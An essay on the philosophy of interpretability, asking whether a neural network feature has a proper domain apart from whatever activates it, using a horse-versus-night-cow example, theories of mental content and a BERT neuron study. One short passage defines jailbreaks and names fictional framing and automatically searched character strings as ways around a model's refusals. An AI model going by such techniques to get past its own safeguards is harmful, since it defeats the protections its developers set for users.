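# Whether a neural network feature has a proper domain apart from what activates it

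## What is a learned feature, and what would it mean for one to fire wrongly?

A feature of an artificial neural network is a property that the network detects in its inputs, or the part of the network that detects it. Features form during training rather than being programmed by hand, and researchers work out afterwards what each one detects, mostly by collecting the inputs that activate it. If part of an image classifier activates strongly for photographs of horses and little or not at all for other photographs, researchers will label that part a horse feature.

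Suppose this horse feature also responds to a photograph of a cow in a field at night. We could describe the feature as a horse detector that made a mistake, perhaps because the cow's dark outline resembled a horse's. We could also describe it as a detector of things that are either horses or cows at night, in which case it worked correctly. Both descriptions fit every response the feature has ever given. But an engineer who accepts the first will try to make the network better at telling horses from cows, while one who accepts the second will correct the feature's label and leave the network alone.

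### Neurons, directions and latents

A neural network passes its input through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights set in training, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons encode visual attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge". This idea looked less plausible as networks grew, and many researchers now look for features in patterns across many neurons.

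The activations of a layer with *n* neurons form a list of *n* numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of *n* dimensions, the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the neurons. To measure how far the layer's state extends along a direction, one takes a dot product: multiply each neuron's activation by the matching entry of the direction, then add the results. Take a layer of three neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and some invented figures. A horse by day produces the activations (3, 4, 1), and the dot product is

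0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5.0.

A cow by day produces (0, 1, 6) and scores 0.8. The cow at night produces (3, 2, 5) and scores 3.4. If we count the direction as firing when the score is above 2, it fires for the horse and the cow at night but not for the cow by day. Many other states of the layer, such as (5, 0.5, 0), would also score 3.4, so we can't tell from the score alone what kind of input produced it.

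Nobody knows beforehand which directions matter, and there may be more of them than the layer has neurons, because a network can pack in extra features by letting their directions overlap (superposition). A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its task is to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, and each item in the dictionary is a latent. In the simplest version, a latent's activation on a layer state *x* is

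f(x) = max(0, e · x + b),

where *e* is the direction that the latent reads and *b* is an offset. The autoencoder then multiplies each latent's activation by a second direction, which belongs to that latent, and adds up the results to rebuild *x* as nearly as it can. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many latents at once. With (0.6, 0.8, 0) as the reading direction and an offset of −2, the latent's activation is 3.0 for the horse, 1.4 for the cow at night and 0 for the cow by day.

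Horses appear nowhere in that training objective. A person or another model names the latent later, after looking through the inputs that activate it. The dictionary also depends on the experimenter's choices. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which different settings produce more or fewer items, at a finer or coarser grain, with no principled way to choose between them. One dictionary might have a single latent for horses, while a larger one has several, for horses' heads, grazing horses and so on. Many researchers treat this as a defect that better methods will remove. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge each decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. If they are right, we can ask whether a particular latent has misfired, but the network may have no single list of features to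 ask about.

### The carrier and the content

The word "feature" has already had two meanings above, and the research literature is no more consistent. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on interpretability by a philosopher of cognitive science, collects examples. In their 2020 paper on circuits in image models, Olah and colleagues write that weights connect features to one another, which makes features parts of the network. But they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are features of dogs. Elhage and colleagues, writing in 2022, mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they sometimes call directions and neurons features too.

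Philosophers commonly distinguish the vehicle of a representation, or its carrier, from its content. The carrier is the internal thing that represents, such as a neuron, a direction or a pattern of activity. The content is what it represents, such as an object, a property or a category. On a map, the printed lines are the carrier and the terrain is the content. Studying carriers and studying contents call for different methods. Researchers are studying carriers when they look for the layer that contains the curve detectors, and contents when they test whether a model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things.

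The two descriptions of the cow at night have the same carrier, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), but differ in the content they attribute to it. Anyone can compute the direction's score on any photograph. The direction can be mistaken only if it has a content that the input may fail to match.

Much machine learning research does not use content in this demanding sense. Williams and colleagues observe that many researchers call any intermediate pattern of activation a "representation". In *Use and usability*, a review of the concept across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the most permissive usage, in which an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. They illustrate its limits with a person who puts on prismatic glasses that flip the visual image. At first the wearer reaches left for an object on the right, and the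 natural explanation is that the visual system has misrepresented the object's location. Yet the wearer's internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, because the flip is perfectly regular. Information alone therefore gives no reason to speak of an error. The permissive usage is still useful for studying how much of its input a layer preserves, but under it a horse feature cannot fire wrongly.

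### Actual and proper domains

The anthropologist Dan Sperber (1994) provided a vocabulary for such errors in *The modularity of thought and the epidemiology of representations*, which discusses mental modules, specialised mechanisms in the human mind for tasks such as recognising faces. A module processes only stimuli that meet its input conditions, and all the stimuli that meet them make up its actual domain. Its proper domain is the category of things in the world that it has the function of informing the organism about. Sperber (2005) says in *Modularity and relevance* that the input conditions usually pick out members of the proper domain imperfectly but effectively.

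Each of the two domains can include things the other excludes. In *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity*, Sperber and Hirschfeld use the example of a snake detector. A snake that looks like a piece of wood belongs to the detector's proper domain but doesn't meet its input conditions, while a piece of wood that looks like a snake meets them but is outside the proper domain. Because recognition is probabilistic, they think the two domains of any module are unlikely ever to match exactly.

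The same definitions apply to a network feature, taken as a carrier. Let *a(x)* be its activation on an input *x*, and let *t* be the threshold above which it counts as firing. Its actual domain *A* is the set of inputs for which *a(x)* is greater than *t*, whether they are photographs, drawings or computer-made noise. Its proper domain *P* is the set of inputs it is supposed to respond to, if there is any fact about that. A misfire is an input in *A* but not in *P*, and a miss is an input in *P* but not in *A*. Anyone with access to the network can test whether an input belongs to *A* by running the network on it.

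Adjusting the threshold changes *A* but does not determine *P*. At a threshold of 2, the actual domain includes both the cow at night, which scores 3.4, and a horse in fog, which scores 3.1. At a threshold of 4, it includes neither. Whether this change has removed a misfire (the cow) and introduced a miss (the horse) depends on what the feature is for.

Some mismatches arise because an input has evolved or been designed to exploit a detector. Hover flies are good food for many insect-eating birds, but they have evolved the black and yellow stripes of wasps, which activate the birds' wasp detectors. Sperber and Hirschfeld class this as exploitation of the module by another species, and camouflage as the opposite manoeuvre, which produces misses. People also exploit one another's detectors. Portraits, masks and caricatures all engage the mechanism for recognising faces, though none of them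 is a face. A caricature may engage it by exaggerating the features that matter most. A face with make-up on, however, is a real face that someone has altered to change how others see it, and Sperber and Hirschfeld place it inside the proper domain. So a detector does not necessarily misfire when it responds to an input designed to act on it.

In this account, a mechanism's proper domain depends on its function, which comes mainly from evolution. The two statements of the idea differ slightly about which environment counts. Sperber and Hirschfeld refer to the problems and opportunities of the species' ancestral environment. Sperber gives the example of a module that accepts certain patterns of sound, which almost always come from speech in a particular language "in the environment where this module operates". The difference hardly matters for an animal whose surroundings have changed little,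 but it matters more for a network that learned from one collection of images and now works on another. Sperber also counts reading among the modular skills, although writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a mechanism specially for it. He suggests that learning adapts brain tissue that was already specialised for something similar. The account therefore allows a mechanism to acquire a proper domain by learning, but it does not by itself explain how a network could acquire one.

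### The wrong stimulus for a nerve

Physiologists met a version of this problem in the nineteenth century. They call light the adequate stimulus of the retina, meaning the kind of stimulus to which it is suited. Yet pressure on the eye also makes people see flashes of light, even in the dark. Woodward, in *Hermann Lotze's Critique of Johannes Muller's Doctrine of Specific Sense Energies*, repeats a textbook demonstration in which pressing on the right eyeball produces a dark disc at the left margin of the visual field.

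The German physiologist Johannes Müller generalised such cases into the law of specific nerve energies, which he first stated in 1826 and spelled out in his handbook of physiology in 1838. Any stimulus that excites a given sensory pathway, whether chemical, mechanical or electrical, produces the one kind of sensation that belongs to that pathway, and the same stimulus produces different sensations in different senses. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, in its account of his work, gives the example of a pinch, which may register as light, sound or pain, depending on the nerve. Isaac (2019), in *Realism without tears I*, describes the law's fundamental idea as being that we directly sense the activity of our nerves and not the qualities of external bodies. On Isaac's reading, Müller thought that regularities among sensations still give us knowledge of how external things are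 related.

The philosopher Hermann Lotze criticized the law in 1842. He separated two claims in it, that every nerve reacts to an inadequate stimulus in its own characteristic way, and that it reacts in no other way. He complained that the whole doctrine had grown from a single observation, the reported flash of light when someone cuts the optic nerve. The difficulty about wrong stimuli requires only the first claim, and the light we see when a fingertip presses on the eye is enough evidence of that claim for the eye. A later objection, which Woodward calls standard, is that nerve impulses are much the same in every nerve, so the quality of a sensation must depend on where the impulses go or on their pattern. On this view, nerves are more like artificial networks, where an activation of 3.4 is the same number whichever feature has it.

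Isaac also reports a 1966 objection by the psychologist J. J. Gibson that Müller had built on an atypical case of marginal importance for perception. This may well be fair about everyday seeing, but atypical cases are the ones that matter here, because a detector of horses and a detector of horses-or-night-cows respond identically to every ordinary horse.

If a finger and a lamp produce the same kind of sensation, the kind of sensation cannot be what makes the finger the wrong stimulus. Physiologists have called it wrong on two other grounds, sensitivity and adaptation. *Sensory Receptors*, a textbook chapter, defines the adequate stimulus as the form of energy to which a receptor preferentially responds, and a retina responds to far less energy as light than as pressure. On the adaptation account, which physiologists were already using early in the twentieth century, the adequate stimulus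 is the one that evolution fitted the receptor to receive. By this standard, electricity from a laboratory instrument is never adequate, however well it excites the receptor, because receptors did not evolve to detect it.

The two grounds support the same conclusion about light and pressure, which may be why textbooks seldom need to choose between them. They can support different conclusions about a horse feature. Suppose a synthetic pattern that no one would take for a horse activates the feature more strongly than any photograph of a horse does. If sensitivity is the standard, the pattern is the adequate stimulus and real horses are a weak substitute. If adaptation is the standard, horses could still be the adequate stimulus, provided that something in the network's history can play the part of evolution. Sensitivity is also a fact about responses, so anyone who relies on it is still relying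 only on activations. An engineer also can't distinguish the stimuli by their form of energy, as a physiologist can, because horses and cows both reach the network as arrays of pixel values.

### The facts that could settle it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong output. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of a cow "horse" after someone adds faint, calculated noise, even though the photograph still looks like a cow to people.

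A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, the user may put the forbidden request in a fictional story or add a string of characters that an automated search has found to work.

In both cases, an observer may want to say that a feature inside the network fired when it should not have, or stayed silent when it should have fired. This assumes that the feature has a proper domain. The question is then which facts, other than the activations themselves, could determine that domain.

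Facts other than the activations must fix a feature's proper domain, because even a complete record of the activations would give only the actual domain. If the two domains were the same by definition, no feature could misfire. A feature that fired on horses and on cows at night would always be correctly detecting "horse or cow at night" (philosophers call this the disjunction problem). Correlations don't single out one content either. Baker and colleagues give the example of simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a brighter patch beside a darker one. Such a cell's activity carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and an element of texture, and on the permissive usage it represents all three at once.

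Williams and colleagues describe the general problem as finding a theory of content, an account of what makes a representation stand for cats and not for dogs or cat-shaped things. Candidates for what determines a learned feature's content include its training history, how later parts of the network use its activation, and standards that people or the data supply from outside. A successful candidate must allow that some activations are wrong. It must also settle whether the feature represents "horse" or "horse or cow at night" without relying on a researcher's label for the feature, since that label is in dispute. Perhaps no candidate can do both, in which case "misfire" would describe a mismatch between a feature and someone's expectations of it.

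## Why not say that a feature stands for whatever activates it?

The simplest theory of content is that a feature stands for whatever activates it. Philosophers call the same idea about minds the crude causal theory, and it leads to the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. On the crude theory, her belief represents "a cat or a small fox", so her belief is true.

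Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, gave the problem its best-known form. Many philosophers who took it up, including Fodor, still thought that causes fix content, and they looked for a way to distinguish the causes that do so from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists some causes that a theory must exclude from the content of a thought about dogs, including foxes in poor light, LSD, microelectrodes in the brain and a question about what kind of animal is named Fido. It reports no agreed way to exclude them.

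### Mistaken features and features with several meanings

Interpretability researchers often begin with correlations too. For example, they look for a direction that is active when a photograph contains a horse and inactive when it doesn't. A direction that also responds to cows at night fails this test, and a researcher will probably call it polysemantic (having several unrelated meanings). But if the network sometimes misclassifies cows as horses, its real horse feature will also fail the test, and the researcher may reject the direction they were looking for.

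Imagine two captioning networks, each with a direction that responds to horses, and also to cows at night. Suppose the two directions have the same activation on every photograph. In the first network, later layers produce the caption "a horse" whenever the direction is active, so cows at night get the wrong caption. It is natural to say that this direction makes mistakes. In the second network, later layers combine the direction with another that responds to horns, and cows at night get the right caption. Here the direction is one of several partial clues, and its response to cows at night is not a mistake. A network can recognise everything correctly with components that each respond to an odd mixture of things, as long as it has enough of them in the right combination. A method that only compares activations with photographs will give the same result for both networks.

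In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make a related objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Its proponents found that larger and more capable models arrange the same inputs more similarly in their activation spaces, and suggested that the models are converging because they all approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren answer that such measurements can't explain why a state has one content and not another, or separate a correct representation from an error. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed mathematically that the number of possible accidental correlations grows with the size of the models, and found that many of the reported similarities disappeared when they controlled for this. Anyone who compares thousands of latents with thousands of candidate labels should expect some accidental matches too.

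### What a correlational rule prefers

A rule that chooses labels by correlation may do worse than leave the choice open. It may favour the disjunction. Suppose that horses appear in 10% of scenes and cows at night in 1%, never together. The feature fires on 90% of the horses, 60% of the night cows and nothing else. A common measure of correlation is mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing whether a label applies reduces our uncertainty about whether the feature fires. The uncertainty about an event of probability *p*, in bits, is

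h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The mutual information between a label *L* and firing is then

I = h(P(fires)) − [P(L) × h(P(fires | L)) + P(not L) × h(P(fires | not L))].

The feature fires on a horse in 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.090 of all scenes, and on a night cow in 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. Altogether it fires in 0.096 of scenes, so our uncertainty about whether it fires, before we know any label, is h(0.096) = 0.456 bits.

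The feature fires on 0.9 of the scenes that the label "horse" covers, and h(0.9) = 0.469. It fires on 0.006 / 0.90 = 0.0067 of the scenes that the label doesn't cover, and h(0.0067) = 0.058. The remaining uncertainty is 0.10 × 0.469 + 0.90 × 0.058 = 0.099 bits, so the label shares 0.456 − 0.099 = 0.357 bits with firing.

The label "horse or night cow" covers 0.11 of scenes. The feature fires on 0.096 / 0.11 = 0.873 of them, and h(0.873) = 0.550. It never fires on scenes outside the label, so those add no uncertainty about firing. The remaining uncertainty is 0.11 × 0.550 = 0.060 bits, so the label shares 0.456 − 0.060 = 0.396 bits with firing.

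Under the rule, the feature's label is therefore "horse or night cow". With the label "horse", the feature misfires in 0.6% of scenes and misses a horse in 1%. With the label "horse or night cow", it never misfires, but it misses one of these animals in 1.4% of scenes.

A correlational rule does leave some room for misfires. If the feature fired on only one night cow in ten, "horse" would score higher, at 0.382 bits to 0.367. The result changes when the proportion reaches between a fifth and a quarter. So under this rule, confusing night cows with horses counts as an error only if it is rare. If it is common, night cows count as part of what the feature detects. This is an odd standard of error, since we normally think a detector is worse if it makes the same mistake more often.

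The label "whatever activates this feature" does even better than "horse or night cow". It leaves no uncertainty about whether the feature fires, so it shares the full 0.456 bits. If we allow every possible label, none can score higher than this one. The rule then returns the feature's actual domain, which makes both misses and misfires impossible.

We could penalize labels for being complicated, but this would favor "horse" only when there are few scenes. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, treat hypotheses about meaning as statistical models so that they can apply the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard method that scores a model by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. If "horse or night cow" is penalized for one extra parameter, its advantage in fit of about 0.038 bits per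 scene outweighs the penalty after 38 scenes on average, and image models train on millions. They also point out that a belief can be false if its content only has to be positively correlated with it. But firing is positively correlated with "horse", "horse or night cow" and "animal", so positive correlation alone isn't enough to decide between them.

### Counting only the causes from a learning period

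Fred Dretske's causal theory, one of the most influential, began with a strict notion of information. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a state indicates that a horse is present only if a horse is present and, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of a horse is 1. In the worked example, the probability of a horse given that the feature fires is 0.090 / 0.096, or about 94%, so firing doesn't indicate a horse. The probability of a horse or a night cow is 1, so firing does indicate that one of the two is present. We could restore "horse" by making daylight a background condition, but we would need a reason for choosing daylight.

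Other causal theorists have appealed to normal conditions, and Fodor had two objections. Even if only horses activate the feature in good light, its content might be "horse in good light". And if it does mean "horse" in good light, we still have to explain why it keeps that meaning in the dark, when it responds to other things.

Dretske's solution was to count only what happens while the creature is learning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a teacher trains a learner in good conditions to tell real dogs from foxes, stuffed dogs and so on, until an internal state has acquired the function of responding to dogs. If a fox causes the state after that, the learner has made a mistake. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning. This is a fair point about children, who refine their use of a word for years, but it is weaker for a neural network. Engineers usually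 stop training at a definite time and fix the weights, although they may resume training later.

Fodor's other objection does apply to networks. Suppose the learner sees its first fox just after training ends, and the fox causes the dog state. The same fox would have caused that state on the last day of training. So we could just as well say that the learner acquired a state for dogs or foxes but had never met a fox. Similarly, if a network trained without any cows at night, its feature would still have fired on some of them had they been in the collection. If they were in the collection, as 1% of its scenes, the feature was already firing on 60% of them during training, so the restriction to training doesn't exclude them.

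The feature's content can't be limited to the animals that appeared in training, because the feature must also be right about horses born since. Its content has to extend to other animals of some kind, but the animals in the training photographs belong to many kinds, including "horse", "horse or night cow" and "large animal with a dark outline". In Dretske's story, the teacher chooses the kind, because she is teaching the learner about dogs. Fodor objected to this too, since her intention already has content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. For a classifier, the people who labelled the photographs may play the teacher's part, in which case the standard comes from them. The alternative is that training itself selects a function for the feature, but then selection sets the standard, and it no longer matters when the causes occurred.

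### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory places no restriction on time or lighting. Its central idea is that a fox can make someone think of a dog only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still have this effect if foxes did not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement, a state means *X* if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that *X*s cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because *X*s do, and the reverse is not true.
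3. This dependence holds at a single time, and isn't a matter of which link came first.

The third condition deals with cases such as a dog that salivates at a bell because it once salivated at food. The theory seems to give the right result for the horse feature. Breaking the feature's link with horses would presumably also break its link with cows at night, but we could break the link with cows at night without breaking the link with horses.

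We can try this on a network by changing its weights. Take the earlier direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) as the feature's weights, again with a threshold of 2, so that the horse (3, 4, 1) scores 5.0 and the night cow (3, 2, 5) scores 3.4. We break each link with the smallest possible change to the weights, measured by the sum of the squared changes. Breaking the horse's link leaves weights of about (0.25, 0.34, −0.12). The horse then scores exactly 2, which is too low to fire, and the night cow's score falls to 0.9, so its link breaks too. Breaking the night cow's link instead leaves about (0.49, 0.73, −0.18), and the horse still scores 4.2. The night cow's link therefore depends on the horse's but not the reverse, as Fodor's theory requires.

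But this result depends on the relative strength of the two responses. Suppose a synthetic pattern produces the activations (6, 8, 2), for a score of 10. The smallest weight change that stops the feature from firing for this pattern also stops it from firing for the horse, whose score falls to 1.0. The smallest change that stops it from firing for the horse leaves the pattern at 4.0, so the feature still fires for the pattern. By the same test, the feature would now stand for the synthetic pattern, and its responses to horses would be mistakes. If we allow larger changes, even the first result becomes uncertain. Weights of (0.6, 0, 0.1) give the night cow 2.3 and the horse only 1.9, so they break the link with the horse alone. To get "horse" from asymmetric dependence, we must first decide which changes count as breaking a link and which causes the test should consider.

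Anyone who thinks changing weights is the wrong way to interpret a dependence between laws still has to say what to change instead. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight*, a critique of Fodor's theory, argues that we must ask whether the relevant laws show the required dependence in actual cases, and that it isn't enough to consider hypothetical cases in which they do.

Philosophers have objected that a microelectrode in the right place could presumably cause almost any brain state, whether or not dogs cause it, so almost no state would satisfy the second condition. The objection applies even more easily to networks, because researchers can write an activation directly into a layer, and it will take effect even if no photograph of a horse has ever activated the feature. The theory must therefore exclude direct interventions, but it can't exclude them for having nothing to do with horses,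 because that would assume the content it is meant to explain.

### The strongest statistical dependence

Some philosophers and neuroscientists have tried to improve the correlational rule itself. Eliasmith's *Neurosemantics and Categories* (2005) proposes that a set of neurons refers to whichever cause has the highest statistical dependence with its activity across all stimulus conditions. The cause must lie outside the nervous system, because otherwise it would usually be another set of neurons. An error occurs when the cause with the highest dependence on a particular occasion differs from the one with the highest dependence overall. For example, a "dog" response caused by a cat in bad light is an error because the response depends most on dogs across all conditions, even though it depends most on the cat in that light.

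Eliasmith considers two disjunctions that might have a higher dependence with the "dog" neurons than "dog" does. He rejects "dogs or this cat" because, over all conditions, the cat has a higher dependence with a different set of neurons, the "cat" ones. He excludes "dogs or this cat under these conditions" because it mentions a stimulus condition. If that condition is darkness, for example, we can't ask how strongly activity depends on something-in-the-dark under all conditions, because most conditions aren't dark.

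The second answer would remove "horse or night cow" from the list of labels, since night is a stimulus condition. "Horse or cow" would remain, but if another 9% of scenes contain cows by day, that label covers 20% of scenes and shares only 0.256 bits with firing, compared with 0.357 bits for "horse". So the rule gives the ordinary answer once the list excludes night cows, but the rule itself doesn't determine what is on the list. Eliasmith relies on the sciences for that. He says that a population of neurons represents an object's position and not the square of its position, because position is a standard scientific category, and he suggests that we could also use other scientific theories to decide what counts as a change in stimulus conditions. This may be reasonable for neuroscience, but it is less clearly right for a network that has only received images, because darkness is as much a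 part of its input as an animal's shape.

Other disjunctions involve no stimulus conditions. Suppose the feature also fires on mules in full daylight. Eliasmith's first answer rules out "horse or mule" only if something else in the network depends more strongly on mules. A large sparse autoencoder might have a latent for mules when a small one doesn't, so whether the feature has misfired would depend on the size of the dictionary.

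The psychologist Marius Usher had proposed a similar rule in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), on which a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, adds that when we compare objects we should look at how probable the state is given each object. A vulnerable animal's "danger" state can then represent danger even though it raises many false alarms and danger is seldom present. In the worked example, the probability of firing is 0.9 given a horse, 0.6 given a night cow and 0.873 given either, so "horse" now scores higher than the disjunction. But the measure favours narrow categories over broad ones, which is the opposite of mutual information's bias. If the feature fires on 99% of horses photographed from the side, then "horse from the side" scores higher than "horse", and activation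 by a horse facing the camera counts as an error. Usher compares a kind with "any other kind known by the network", which may well exclude horses from the side, but this assumes that we already know which kinds the network knows.

According to Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, a mental term refers to whichever natural kind is most efficient at causing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one kind causes a term on four of six encounters and another on three of three. The term refers to the second kind, although that kind caused it less often in total. The theory applies only to terms for natural kinds. A fox on a dark night is not a natural kind, so a term can't refer to a disjunction that includes it. But a network might have a feature for song titles or for sentences that begin with a date, and the restriction would not help there because those are not natural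 kinds either.

All these theories also have trouble with the chain of causes between an animal and a feature. A horse activates the feature through an array of pixel values, and in an ordinary image classifier those values completely determine the activation. The feature must therefore depend at least as strongly on patterns of pixels as on horses. Eliasmith's rule excludes causes inside the system, but the pixel array is the network's input, so we would need a further reason to say that the feature stands for the animal rather than the pixels.

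The statistical approach still has the advantage of tracking what a state responds to now. Usher describes experiments by Freedman and colleagues, who trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs and then gave them a different task. Some neurons that had responded to cats began responding to the property that mattered in the new task, which Usher says was having long legs. He thinks these neurons now represent animals with long legs, whatever their history. A feature whose responses change when engineers retrain a network is a similar case. Usher also denies that an error has to be a malfunction, because noisy processing will miscategorise some things even when it works normally. Both points are compatible with a statistical rule, provided that something else supplies the list of categories.

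### One neuron in four collections of text

Frequencies also have to be measured over some population of scenes. Suppose we move the horse feature to a night camera, where horses appear in 1% of scenes and night cows in 10%, and keep its response rates the same. The mutual information between each animal's presence and the feature's firing, in bits, changes as follows.

| Label | Ordinary scenes | Night camera |
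|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.357 | 0.031 |
| Night cow | 0.011 | 0.192 |
| Horse or night cow | 0.396 | 0.257 |
| Whatever activates the feature | 0.456 | 0.362 |

A researcher who had to choose between "horse" and "night cow" would choose differently in the two places, although nothing inside the network has changed.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found something similar in BERT, a language model from Google. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 final-layer activations at a special marker that stands for the whole sentence. They then looked for the sentences that activated a given neuron most strongly.

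In the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Johnny Cash. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described events. In the novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Someone who searched only one collection would have found a clear and consistent meaning.

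To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators judge whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern. Some sets were the top ten for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, some were the top ten for one of 33 random directions, and 29 were random selections of sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not how they had been selected. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of the random selections. But the patterns changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

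Randomly chosen directions in BERT looked as meaningful as neurons, though there was no apparent reason for the network to use them. A consistent theme among the examples that activate a direction most strongly is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction to detect the theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the texts. The four collections occupy distinct regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region in each. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so neighbouring sentences will share a theme even if the direction has nothing to do with it. The annotators contributed too, since some saw patterns much more readily than others.

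The study doesn't rule out stable meanings for BERT's directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted individual words at five levels of activation. In 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, as activation rose, with the same trend in all four collections. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show a steady trend in any one collection, but almost none would show the same trend in all four. The search for top sentences also covers only extreme activations, so it could miss a property that neuron 221 tracks across its whole range.

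Neuron 221 presents much the same choice as the horse feature. Its content may be disjunctive, covering song questions, dated events and people taking things out of pockets, or it may be just one of these, with the neuron misfiring on the rest. The neuron may also respond to something that none of these labels describes. Searching only the kind of text on which BERT trained would not settle the question, because BERT trained on both Wikipedia and books, two of the sources that gave different patterns. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) instead constructs artificial inputs that activate a neuron strongly. This avoids choosing a collection of text, but like the physiologists' standard of sensitivity, it may favour a synthetic stimulus over an ordinary one.

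### Whether labels are only summaries

We might accept all of this and conclude that the question was a bad one. On a deflationary view, a label such as "horse" is shorthand for predictions about what will activate the feature and what will happen if someone suppresses or amplifies it. Beyond those predictions, there is no fact about whether it is really a horse feature. Interpretability researchers need to know what a feature does, not what it is for. If a network classifies a cow as a horse, an accurate description of its behaviour will include the error, and we can debug the network or assess its safety without deciding which label is correct.

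Much of this is right. In the worked example, someone who wants to predict when the feature will fire should use the label "horse or night cow", or better still a list of response rates: 90% for horses, 60% for night cows, and 0% for everything else. The list does not refer to a proper domain. If new photographs show that the list is inaccurate, the researcher, not the feature, was mistaken, and the list can be corrected. The BERT result fits this view too. "Questions about songs" was a bad label for neuron 221 because it did not predict what would activate the neuron in other texts, and researchers could discover that without knowing what the neuron was for.

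Researchers also use a feature's label to predict its response to inputs they haven't examined, so the label can't be only a summary of past responses. A record of the feature's responses to a million photographs is compatible with any number of labels that imply different responses to the next photograph. If the record contains no cows at night, "horse" and "horse or night cow" fit it equally well and have the same mutual information with the feature's firing. A researcher who chooses between them is predicting how the feature will behave, and can't support that prediction by saying that the label summarises the record.

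This is a problem for the deflationary view insofar as it recommends stopping at correlations, but it doesn't show that the feature has a proper domain. The claim about the next photograph is about the feature's actual domain. A researcher can test it by running the network on photographs of cows at night, and the label that better predicts the activations is the better label, even if it is disjunctive.

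The two descriptions also differ in what they let us predict beyond activations. Take the two captioning networks, whose directions respond identically to every photograph, and suppose engineers train both a little longer on night scenes with correct captions. In the first network, where the direction leads to the caption "a horse", we should expect training to change something. The direction may stop responding to cows at night, or later layers may learn to discount it. The second network already captions those scenes correctly, so there is little reason for anything to change. If someone suppresses the direction on a photograph of a cow at night, the first network may stop producing the wrong caption, while the second may lose part of what it needs to produce the right one. We have good grounds for predicting these differences if we describe the first direction as a horse detector that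 makes mistakes and the second as a partial clue, but not if we know only what activates them.

A deflationist can also accept these predictions, since they are all about what a network does or would do. Deflationism therefore survives in a broader form, which counts a feature's effects on later layers and its changes under training as part of its behaviour. This broader view no longer supports the proposal that a feature stands for whatever activates it. It also leaves open whether the additional facts only help us predict the network or also make some of the feature's activations wrong.

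## Can training history determine what a feature is supposed to respond to?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. On the etiological theory of functions, which most teleosemantic philosophers accept, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier parts of the same type. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and reproduce, while the sound was a by-product. Because function depends on this history, a heart that disease has left unable to pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say that it is failing.

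Training history might give a feature a proper domain. If training kept the feature because it responded to horses, responding to horses could be its function even when it responds to something else. This kind of norm is descriptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that teleosemantic theorists do not think a function by itself implies anything about what ought to happen.

### From functions to contents

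A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are often flies, but a dark pellet would trigger the same response. The frog's visual system sends a signal to the mechanism that controls the tongue. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea would all derive the signal's content from functions, but they look at different parts of the process.

Millikan looks at the consumer of the signal, which here is the tongue mechanism. Frogs have this mechanism because it fed their ancestors, and it could do so in the usual way only when there was food where the tongue went. The signal therefore represents food, and the pellet causes an error. The signal need not have been reliable, as long as it was right often enough to be useful. A beaver's tail slap represents danger because other beavers have escaped danger often enough by diving when they heard it.

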